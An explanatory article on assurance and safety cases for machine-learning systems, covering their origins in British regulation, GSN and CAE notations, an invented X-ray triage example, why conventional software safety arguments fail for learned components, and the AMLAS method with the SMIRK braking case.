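# Assurance cases for machine-learning systems and why no standard methodology yet exists

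## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as security, fairness or reliability, in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The assurance case generalises the older idea of a safety case. British nuclear operators have had to produce safety cases since the 1960s, and operators of chemical plants, oil platforms, railways and military equipment have since followed.

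Many newer systems contain a learned component, such as an image classifier, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data rather than wrote as program logic. There is still no agreed way to write an assurance case for such a component, and existing proposals differ on what the argument should be based on. They all take their vocabulary from the older safety case.

A definition of a safety case that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in 2007 recurs in the literature, including in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It requires the argument and its evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore covers one application in one environment, and an operator who changes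 either has to review the case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, use its June 2026 guide, *Safety cases*, to help them judge safety cases. The guide distinguishes claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release" in normal operation and in anticipated faults. An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, including calculations, experimental results, operating experience and data on how well people perform a task. A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones, so a full case is shaped like a tree, with evidence at the bottom.

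The argument is the part of an assurance case that authors most easily neglect. *Argument-based assurance cases*, AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, inadvertently gives an example. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that its developers trained it on deliberately distorted examples, and the evidence is a record that they did so. A sceptic can accept the record and still doubt that the training worked. Feakins and colleagues find a starker gap in a published template for AI systems. There, a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack has evidence but no argument, so a reader who doubts the claim has no reasoning to challenge.

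An author also records the context, assumptions and justifications for the claims. Context fixes the scope of a claim and the meaning of its terms. An assumption is a statement the author takes as true without further backing. A justification explains why the author chose a particular claim as a way of meeting the goal. ONR also expects operators to state the limits of a case, including any period after which it lapses. Every case contains assumptions, and authors write them down so that somebody may notice when one stops being true.

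The last term is the defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. For example, a reviewer might object that nobody tested the brakes in the wet.

### Two notations

Most people who draw their assurance arguments as diagrams use one of two notations, both from the 1990s. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) credits the founding work on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and the founding work on Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) to Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at Adelard, a London consultancy. Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described how people argue from facts to conclusions in everyday disputes.

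A GSN diagram reads from the top down. The author writes each claim in a rectangle, called a goal. Below a goal, the author may add a parallelogram, called a strategy, to explain how the goal is split into smaller ones. Each branch ends in a circle, called a solution, which points to a piece of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. Feakins and colleagues stress that a solution is only a reference to data or results, never a claim. If a test report shows that a valve closes within two seconds, the author has to state that in a goal above the circle, where a reviewer can challenge it.

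CAE serves the same purpose as GSN, with three main kinds of node: claims, arguments and evidence. The practical difference is where the author writes the reasoning for a step. In CAE, it goes in an argument node between the claim and its support. In GSN, it goes in a strategy box, but an author may leave the box out and connect goals directly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, chose CAE for driverless vehicles and also concluded that structured cases in general need more emphasis on reasoning and evidence if people are to accept them.

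GSN has the wider documented use. According to 2014 figures cited by Feakins and colleagues, three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case built on it. In the nuclear industry, ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation, and a case written in plain paragraphs is acceptable if its logic holds.

### A small case, built step by step

In this example, a hospital's radiologists read adult chest X-rays in order of arrival. The hospital buys a classifier that labels each new image urgent or routine, and the queue software moves those labeled urgent to the front. An image is urgent if it shows any of a listed set of findings that need treatment within hours, such as a collapsed lung. Radiologists still read every image, so the classifier changes only the order. The details and numbers are invented.

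The hospital starts with the top claim that reordering the queue with this classifier is acceptably safe for adult chest X-rays at this hospital. The context has to define the terms in that claim. "This classifier" means one numbered version of the software, and "at this hospital" means images from its three X-ray machines. "Acceptably safe" needs an acceptance criterion, the stated level of risk or performance at which a claim counts as met. The hospital's criterion is that no image waits more than four hours, radiologists reach urgent images sooner on average than before, and the number of urgent findings they overlook does not rise.

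Next, staff work out how a change in reading order could hurt a patient, even though a radiologist eventually sees every image. If the classifier labels an image of a collapsed lung as routine, that image drops behind every image labeled urgent, and the patient may wait longer than under the old system. The staff find four such hazards, write a sub-claim addressing each, and collect evidence.

| What could go wrong | Sub-claim | Evidence |
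|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels images | It labels at least 95% of urgent images urgent, and at most 10% of routine ones | A test on 4,000 archived images that the developers had not used, each with labels from two radiologists: 388 of 400 urgent images correct (97%), 288 of 3,600 routine images wrongly labelled urgent (8%) |
| An urgent image with the wrong label stays at the back | No image waits more than four hours | Test records for a queue rule that moves any image forward after three hours; a replay of six months of arrivals, with a longest wait of 3 hours 40 minutes |
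| Radiologists relax over images labelled routine | They find as many urgent findings in those images as they did without labels | A reading exercise in which 12 radiologists read comparable sets of images with and without the labels |
| The classifier stops working unnoticed | The queue returns to order of arrival and staff get an alarm | Records of tests in which engineers cut the connection on purpose |

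The table lacks an argument, so it is not yet a case. The argument from the four sub-claims to the top claim is roughly that these are the ways reordering could harm a patient, the hospital has each under control, and reordering is therefore acceptably safe. In GSN, the strategy box would hold the plan of arguing hazard by hazard, which depends on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. The replay of the queue depends on the hospital continuing to employ as many radiologists as it did in those six months, which is also an assumption.

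Each row also needs its own argument. The 97% was measured on archived images, but the sub-claim is about future patients. To link the two, the hospital has to argue that future images will resemble the archived ones closely enough and that the two radiologists labelled the archive correctly.

Suppose the hospital replaced one of its three X-ray machines after collecting the test images, so none of the 4,000 came from the new machine. This is a defeater because the inference from the test result to the sub-claim now fails for about a third of the hospital's images, if the machines share the work equally. The test result is still correct, and the sub-claim may still be true. The hospital can test the classifier on images from the new machine, or it can narrow the top claim to the two older machines and leave images from the new machine in order of arrival. If it does neither, it should write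 the doubt into the case, since ONR expects authors to identify weaknesses openly and explain what they will do about them.

### From nuclear licensing to other industries

Accidents did much to spread the safety case. In 1957 a reactor built to make plutonium caught fire at Windscale, in England. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Habli and colleagues trace the safety case to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to 1965, citing the Nimrod Review, a 2009 British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 is the legal origin of the present system. Its licensing provisions, *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*, allowed only a corporate body to hold a site licence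 and did not let it transfer the licence. A standard licence condition requires the holder to produce and maintain an adequate safety case, as Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases*.

Wilkinson, an offshore-safety official in the Australian government, traces the later steps. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. The disaster at Seveso in Italy followed two years later, and then a European directive that owed much to British thinking after Flixborough. From 1984, British chemical manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major hazards. The offshore oil industry remained outside these developments until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea and 167 men died.

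Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha reported in 1990. Barrell (1992), who then ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive, described the safety case regulations that followed. British defence procurement adopted safety cases in 1996, according to Sujan and colleagues, and car makers have taken an interest more recently. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, notes that few aviation authorities require a safety case, though some operators write them anyway.

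Zotov also quotes the inquiry's central finding: "Compliance with detailed prescriptive Regulations was not sufficient to ensure safety". Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator lists the steps and the operator follows them. Wilkinson's example is a 1965 British rule that, once the tools on a power press had been set, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator states the required result and the operator argues that it has achieved it. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence every dangerous part of machinery securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and what kind of fence was adequate. For the X-ray classifier, a prescriptive rule might require a test on 4,000 images, each labelled by two radiologists. A goal-setting rule might require only that the order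 of the queue not put patients at avoidable risk.

Supporters of safety cases usually give prescriptive rules too little credit. Wilkinson reports that many people attributed a dramatic fall in accidents to the power-press rules, backed by active inspectors, though he doubts that anyone isolated the cause. Prescriptive rules work when their writer already knows how the machine hurts people. Sujan and colleagues summarise the critics' objections, which are that such rules encourage paperwork in place of understanding and hold back industries where the technology changes quickly. Goal-setting has drawbacks too. In Britain the usual goal is to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the operator keeps adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Sujan and colleagues found that the move to such goals confused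 some industries, and that regulators had to supply detailed guidance on what "reasonably practicable" meant.

Working regimes combine safety cases with prescriptive rules. Wilkinson points out that once a regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence by running the plant in any other way, so the operator has in effect written its own prescriptive rules. This arrangement depends on a competent, independent regulator who can stop the activity and who inspects the plant, because in Wilkinson's experience the plant often doesn't match the document.

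### From design to retirement

The operator keeps a safety case for as long as the system exists. For a nuclear site, ONR describes typical stages from early design through construction, commissioning and operation to decommissioning and final site clearance. The case consists mostly of intentions and principles at the design stage but needs full arguments and evidence by operation. Before starting each stage, the operator should have an adequate case for it, and should either resolve open problems from the previous stage or justify going ahead with a plan to address them.

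Once the plant is running, the operator updates the case to reflect changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a case that incorporates every change since construction a "living safety case". If an operator wants to refuel at a power level that the existing case does not cover, it prepares a new case for that operation. ONR also expects a full review at least every ten years unless the operator can justify a longer gap. Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same principle to driverless vehicles. They say a case must establish what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust people need to place in it, whether it is trustworthy enough to start using, and whether it will remain so as its surroundings change and parts of it fail.

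For the X-ray classifier, a design-stage case might contain little more than the four hazards and a plan for testing. The table belongs to the stage just before use. After that, a new X-ray machine, a new version of the software or a decision to include children would each mean reopening the case. Retiring the classifier would too, in a small way, because radiologists who have spent three years with the urgent images at the front of the queue will have to get used to finding them anywhere in it. A full review every ten years may suit a reactor, but a supplier could release several versions of a classifier in a single year.

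### What a standard methodology would have to supply

People in the field sometimes speak as though a notation or a template were a methodology. A standard methodology would have to supply four things:

- agreed steps, so that authors know what to do and in what order, from finding hazards to updating the case in use;
- agreed evidence, meaning the kinds and amounts of testing, analysis or experience that suffice for a given kind of claim;
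- agreed acceptance criteria, so that authors do not choose the pass mark after seeing the results;
- recognition by an assessor who did not write the case and is free to reject it.

British nuclear regulation comes reasonably close on all four. ONR sets out typical stages and contents, and describes what good and bad evidence look like. The law limits radiation dose and requires risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector who had no part in writing the case can assess it and withhold permission. None of this requires a particular notation or a fixed layout, so a methodology can be standard even if the cases look quite different.

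Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) lets an author clearly diagram the claim that a classifier catches 95% of urgent images, but it doesn't help the author decide whether 95% is enough. Argument patterns, which are reusable templates of claims and sub-claims that an author fills in for a particular system, go further and supply some of the steps. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of anyone reusing these patterns, especially between organisations, and attributed this mainly to how few people publish their experience. There are also international standards for assurance cases. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) refers readers to one series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which covers vocabulary and the structure of a case.

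The invented hospital decided for itself to list four hazards, test on 4,000 images, use two radiologists for each image, and set a pass mark of 95%. A second hospital could buy the same classifier, list two hazards, test on 500 images with one radiologist, set the pass mark at 90%, and also call the result an assurance case. An assessor would probably prefer the first case, but without agreed evidence and acceptance criteria, the assessor would have only personal judgement to justify rejecting the second hospital's choices.

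## Why the usual safety arguments do not fit learned components

Safety standards for ordinary software list what its developers must do, so an assessor doesn't have to rely on personal judgement alone. These standards are based on the argument that sufficiently careful development makes dangerous mistakes sufficiently rare. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) finds this principle behind ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Civil aviation relies on it too. Aircraft developers work to numerical limits on how often hardware may fail, but *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for software deliberately contain no such limits. Instead, developers must work more rigorously the worse the effects of an error would be.

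The hospital's X-ray system combines ordinary code with a learned classifier. The queue rule, which moves any image forward after three hours, is ordinary code. A safety argument for it would rely on a full specification, a trace from each requirement to the code, structural test coverage, review by reading the code, and predictable behaviour between tested inputs. It is difficult to use any of these to argue that the classifier is safe.

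### The five links

The specification of the queue rule states, for every waiting time, whether the image should move. Nobody can write the equivalent for the classifier. The hospital can list the findings that make an image urgent, but it cannot define a collapsed lung in terms of pixel values. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of pedestrians. Anything standing upright with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is very likely a pedestrian, but that rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair, and a programmer using it would still have to define a leg. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers use machine learning only where they cannot specify a requirement completely, so developers who follow this advice will not have a full specification for any learned component. For example, a programmer can write code to detect any obstacle within 10 metres, but not to detect every pedestrian within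 10 metres.

Tracing depends on the specification. In the queue, a reviewer can trace the hazard that an urgent image waits too long to the three-hour requirement, and then to the line of code that checks the waiting time, or follow the same path backwards. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numerical weights, and its developers generally cannot identify the ones that deal with collapsed lungs. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that retraining can produce a network that behaves like the previous one but differs greatly inside, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

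Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. In conventional software, a coverage report shows which branches no test has reached, so somebody can write the missing tests. A typical image classifier puts every image through the same sequence of arithmetic, so one test can run all the code and reveal almost nothing. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) concludes that code coverage offers no relevant insight into such a function. Researchers have since proposed coverage measures for networks, but *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) cautions that these may not capture anything that leads to errors.

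A colleague who reads the queue code can notice that the programmer typed 30 hours instead of 3, but nobody can proofread a list of weights. Salay and Czarnecki argue that this is a loss even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on pedestrians and a reader who could follow a pedestrian detector's logic would spot its faults. Some tools produce a written explanation of each prediction, but they refuse to count it as evidence if the tool has merely learned how a person might justify the answer, since it does not describe how the model reached that answer.

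Finally, testers cannot try every input, so they assume that a program behaves predictably between the inputs they do try. Tests at 2 hours 59 minutes, 3 hours and 3 hours 1 minute check most of the queue rule, because the code treats all shorter waits alike. Ordinary programs sometimes violate this assumption, but a reviewer can check by reading the code. With an image classifier, a change too small for a person to see can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann were unsure how often these would occur without an attacker, and valued them mainly as a demonstration that a network can give weight to the wrong features.

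### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

Salay and colleagues counted 75 development techniques in the software part of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units and 41 to the architecture that connects them. They assumed programmers would still write the architecture, and asked whether each of the 34 unit-level techniques would work for a learned component.

About 40% of the usual software safety methods, or roughly 14, do not apply to learned components. For example, a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network. Other methods need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together. Tests at boundary values carry over unchanged because the tester never looks inside the component. Fault injection also carries over, since an engineer can deliberately break links in a network and observe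 the effect.

The 40% figure may understate the loss because a plain count gives a naming rule the same weight as a walk-through. In their 2018 follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and weighted them by how strongly the standard recommends each one. If developers have no specification but can read the implementation, about half the verification methods and half the testing methods no longer apply. If they have a specification but cannot read the implementation, they lose about three-quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems. The methods that still apply are mostly black-box tests, which need someone to say what the right answers are.

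Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to state the purpose of each technique, so that developers could achieve it in another way. The purpose of the naming rule, for example, is to make the implementation easier to understand. They also advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units, so an engineer cannot argue for its safety piece by piece.

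### Faults and insufficiencies

A fault is a departure from the specification. If the queue code waits 30 hours when the specification requires three, it has a fault, and a programmer can fix the code to match. A component has an insufficiency when it works as its developers built it but is still not good enough. The hospital's classifier missed 12 of the 400 urgent images in its test, possibly without anyone at the supplier having made a mistake. Retraining might make it catch some of those 12 but miss other images that it now catches.

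Learned components also have faults, for example in the software that runs the network, but Burton leaves those to existing standards such as ISO 26262. For insufficiencies he uses ISO 21448, a companion standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction. His causal model traces how such a failure happens, and it fits the X-ray classifier well. Suppose the cause is a training archive with few small collapsed lungs. The resulting insufficiency is that the network recognises them unreliably. The triggering condition is the arrival of a patient with a small collapsed lung. The classifier makes an error by labelling the image routine, and a failure follows if nothing later in the system compensates for the wrong label. Engineers can intervene early by collecting more training images or late by adding a check on the output.

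Insufficiencies dominate because some rate of error is normal for a learned component. Salay and colleagues say that designers must assume the component will fail periodically. These errors are not random in the way hardware failures are. Pai notes that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so it will get a given image wrong every time. The failures look random only because nobody knows which image will arrive next.

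Salay and colleagues thought that existing methods of failure analysis would still work, since a learned component fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) complicates this with examples of outputs that are accurate but still dangerous. In one, a lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from lane markings that road workers have removed but are still detectable. In another, an uncrewed aircraft that has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision meets another aircraft head-on, a situation in which the rules of the air require both to bank right. These outputs would pass a test that scored them against the training objective.

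### Data in place of a specification

Developers who cannot write a specification collect training examples instead. A specification covers every case, including those nobody has thought of, but the examples define the correct behavior only in the cases they contain. Good performance on the examples does not verify the network, because training adjusts the network until it fits them. Salay and Czarnecki add that even a representative collection may contain too few dangerous situations, since these are often rare.

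Researchers have proposed two partial substitutes for a complete specification. Developers can write requirements for the data, such as which conditions it must cover. They can also write a partial specification, which rules out some wrong answers without defining the right one. For example, an object at least eight feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian, and a pedestrian shifted to the right in the image is still a pedestrian. Engineers can use such constraints during training or check them while the system runs. But the component must still learn most of the task from examples, so the safety argument depends on whether those examples resemble what the component will encounter in use.

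Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Pai's definition of failure probability makes its effect easy to see:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often that input occurs in real use. The model determines the first term, but the second, called the operational profile, depends on the environment where the model is used.

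Suppose that 360 of the hospital's 400 urgent test images were obvious cases and 40 were subtle, and that the classifier caught 356 of the obvious cases and 32 of the subtle ones. These add up to the 388 correct answers, or 97%. If the hospital then opens a clinic where half the urgent cases are subtle, the same classifier, with no change to its software, will catch about 89% of urgent images there, which is below the 95% pass mark. Statistical bounds on the failure rate have the same weakness, because they hold only for the mix of inputs that the testers sampled. For driving, Burton thinks that nobody can ever describe the mix of inputs perfectly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

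Small engineering changes or the system's own presence can also cause the shift. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann mention a different camera lens, a camera mounted at another height, and human drivers who behave differently once autonomous vehicles share the road.

### Two attempts to write the argument

In their 2017 paper the three authors sketched an assurance case for a network that detects objects in a self-driving car's camera images. Their top claim was that the remaining risk from the detector's insufficiencies is acceptable. Beneath it they put five sub-claims, each directed at a cause of insufficiency:

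- the training data reflects a well-defined environment;
- the detector copes with distribution shift;
- it behaves uniformly across critical kinds of situation;
- it tolerates differences between the computers used for training and those in the car;
- it tolerates changes to the rest of the vehicle.

This list is sensible, and an engineer could use it today, but the requirements at the bottom of the tree lack actual numbers. A typical one is that the detector locate people from a distance of X1, with a sideways accuracy of X2, a false negative rate of X3 and a false positive rate of X4. Somebody else has to derive these values from the design of the whole vehicle. The paper suggests several sources of evidence, including coverage of the training data and black-box tests, but predicts that the case will need entirely new verification techniques.

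Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, took a published medical study with strong results and no stated safety argument, and used Goal Structuring Notation to write down the argument that its results implied. The study's system came from work with patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to recommend one of four levels of referral.

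The evidence for the second network was substantial. Its developers trained it on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients and tested it on 997 other patients, taking the correct answers from their clinical records. They compared it with four retina specialists and four optometrists. When the experts saw only the scans, the network matched the best two and beat the other six. When they also had clinical notes and photographs of the retina, they did better, but the network still matched the best five and beat the other three.

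After Picardi and Habli drew the argument, they could see where it lacked support. The developers had made a separate tissue map partly so that clinicians could understand the basis of a recommendation. The study did not establish how well the map served that purpose or whether clinicians would accept it, so Picardi and Habli marked the claim as undeveloped. The map also explains only what the first network did, and clinicians cannot see how the second network gets from the map to a referral. All the patients came from Moorfields, which serves a diverse population, but there was no evidence that the results would hold at another hospital.

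The argument did not address patient safety directly either. It mainly claimed that the system performs as well as experts or better, and Picardi and Habli ask whether that is an acceptable basis for calling it safe. They found no agreement on what would be good enough. This is a serious gap in an otherwise careful study, because two systems with the same score can make quite different mistakes. One might miss a few patients who need urgent treatment, while the other refers a few healthy ones too quickly.

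### Burton's diagnosis, and whether it still holds

These two cases illustrate a divide that Burton described in 2022. Safety engineers had produced processes and argument structures for machine learning but had not set detailed criteria for the supporting evidence, a problem seen in the 2017 driving case. Machine-learning researchers had produced many metrics, each for one property of a model, but it was unclear whether improving them would ever result in acceptable safety. The retinal study has this second problem.

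Burton proposed combining direct measurements of the failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses, checks that catch errors during operation, and improvements to the design. He expected none of them to be convincing alone. Each metric would have to correspond to a step in the causal model, so that an engineer could explain why a better score means fewer dangerous failures. This requirement is useful, but it does not set numerical targets. In his own example of a pedestrian detector, the acceptance criterion leaves open the required detection rate and the number of images in which the system must achieve it.

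Later work supports the part of the diagnosis about evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reported no industry consensus on which methods suffice to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting. Car makers have since gained ISO/PAS 8800, which specifically covers AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge. It describes how engineers first decide which parts of the system stay under ISO 26262, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models, so they no longer have to apply rules about variable names to a neural network.

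Producing the evidence is still hard. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the process as complex and short of software tools, even for developers who follow AMLAS, a stage-by-stage method from the University of York. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles. Its two test problems are response delay and value alignment, which here means keeping the model's behaviour in line with what people want.

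Linking metrics to acceptable safety has proved harder. ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply this link, so engineers must establish it before they use the standard. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), they must already have analysed the hazards and written requirements for the whole system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that they must also have translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. It finds that no such translation exists for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to the driver in others.

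Pai reports the same gap in aviation guidance and has begun to fill it for one narrow case, a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are still the main protection, so a missed warning counts as minor and the limit is lenient, at one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this among the possible causes, allows for two signs per flight, and arrives at a limit of 1 in 5,000 per flight for failures in which the learned component misses a sign. The network has 12 images to detect the sign in, and the system confirms the sign after a set number of detections. From these figures Pai derives how often the network may miss the sign in a single image, which a machine-learning engineer can test.

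A simplified calculation, which is not Pai's own, shows how much such a target depends on its assumptions. In this example, the permitted chance of missing any one sign is 1 in 5,000, and a single detection is enough to raise the alert. If misses in the 12 images are independent, the network may miss the sign in 49% of images, because 0.49 to the 12th power is about 1 in 5,000. If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the permitted miss rate drops to 0.02%. The right target probably lies between those extremes, because the camera takes the 12 images within a few seconds, in the same light and weather. Engineers would need data on how the network's errors cluster to find out where.

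## The view that existing practice can be extended to machine learning

Safety engineers usually identify the ways a system could hurt somebody, turn those hazards into requirements, and collect evidence that the system meets them. They can do this even when no programmer wrote the system's logic. Researchers at the University of York therefore want engineers to keep this procedure for learned components and look for evidence in new places, such as the training data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides their method, AMLAS, into six stages that engineers follow while they develop the component: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

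Each stage has its own argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, and the completed patterns make up the safety case for the component. The York group designed AMLAS mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before use, such as the hospital's X-ray classifier.

### The six stages

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a component that detects stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images.

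During scoping, the engineers describe the component, the system around it and the operating domain, the set of conditions that the safety claim covers. They then decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. For stop signs, they might ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then derive a limit for a single image from that figure, much as Pai did for No Entry signs. Paterson and colleagues require the component to detect a sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. They also limit false detections to under 1% of images and location errors to 1.2 metres.

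The top claim in the pattern is that the component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment. Scoping produces the documents that define the terms of this claim, not evidence that it is true. The pattern also contains an explicit assumption that the requirements are right, which the engineers have to defend in the safety case for the whole car.

At the requirements stage, engineers translate the safety requirements into requirements that a developer can train and test against. Performance requirements set a score, and robustness requirements list the conditions in which the component must still achieve it. In the example, the detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. It must achieve this score in four levels of rain and four of fog, and for signs up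 to half hidden. Domain experts review the new requirements, or the engineers test them in simulation. The results support the claim that the new requirements are a valid development of the safety requirements.

This translation is easy to get wrong, and the example may contain such an error. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the other 10% and raises no false alarms. Its average precision, measured for a single type of sign and a fixed standard of location accuracy, is 0.90, so it passes. But it misses the sign in 10% of images, twice as many as the safety requirement permits. Paterson and colleagues do tell engineers to show that the chosen score satisfies all three safety requirements, and a reviewer who insisted on seeing this would find the mismatch.

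The data stage begins with requirements. The data should be relevant to the operating domain, cover the conditions on the robustness list, have accurate labels, and include enough examples of each kind of object. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They also find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They produce three separate data sets: development data for training, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data that people independent of the developers collect and manage. A report justifying the requirements, together with the results of checking the data against them, supports the claim that the data is sufficient.

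At the learning stage, the developers train many candidate models, try them on the internal test data, and choose one. If several candidates meet every requirement, the developers must decide how many extra false alarms they would accept to avoid a missed sign. They record these choices in a log, which supports the claim that the type of model, its settings and the development process were appropriate. The internal test results support the claim that the chosen model meets the requirements on that data.

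People who did not develop the model should verify it. Their data should be realistic but harder than average, with cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They might add fog to the images until the detector falls below its required score, then argue that the car will not meet fog that thick. For some networks they can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that small changes to an image will not change the answer, though it does not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. The results support the claim that the model meets its requirements on data the developers never used. The verification team must also justify its choice of data and show that its test computers are representative of those in the car.

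Finally, at the deployment stage, the engineers install the model in the system and list the assumptions it depends on, such as the type of camera and the kinds of images it will receive. In the example, the car's computer needs a lightweight version of the software that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the engineers rerun the verification tests on that version. The integration tests and a report on the hardware support the claim that the deployed component still satisfies its safety requirements. Monitoring is meant to keep the claim true. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose users discovered a new hazard after deployment. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and this discovery prompted a review of the original hazard analysis.

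AMLAS replaces some of what engineers lose when they cannot read a component's logic. Data requirements partly serve as a specification. An engineer can trace a hazard to a safety requirement, a data requirement and a test result, and reviewers can inspect the requirements and the reasons for each design choice. AMLAS also requires engineers to write the argument that developers of learned components tend to leave out, as in the retinal study that Picardi and Habli analysed. It is weakest at replacing predictable behaviour between tested inputs, for which engineers have only more testing and, for some networks, formal verification.

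### A complete case: SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. The team, from Swedish companies and research institutes, published the software, the data and the entire argument.

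A radar detects an object in front of the car. If a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar. If both networks and a few simple rules indicate a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power.

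The operating domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards within it. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which they call ghost braking, and the driver can do almost nothing about that.

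They derived two main requirements from these hazards: recognise pedestrians whenever the radar reports an imminent collision, and reject objects that do not resemble the training data. More detailed requirements set numerical limits on errors. They adapted many of these from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings.

All the data came from the simulator. The team generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The simulator offered only eight human figures, so the team divided them between the data sets. Three went into the development data and two into the internal test data. The remaining three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, appeared only in the verification data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran the verification tests, which used 208,884 images.

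| Requirement | Limit applied | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

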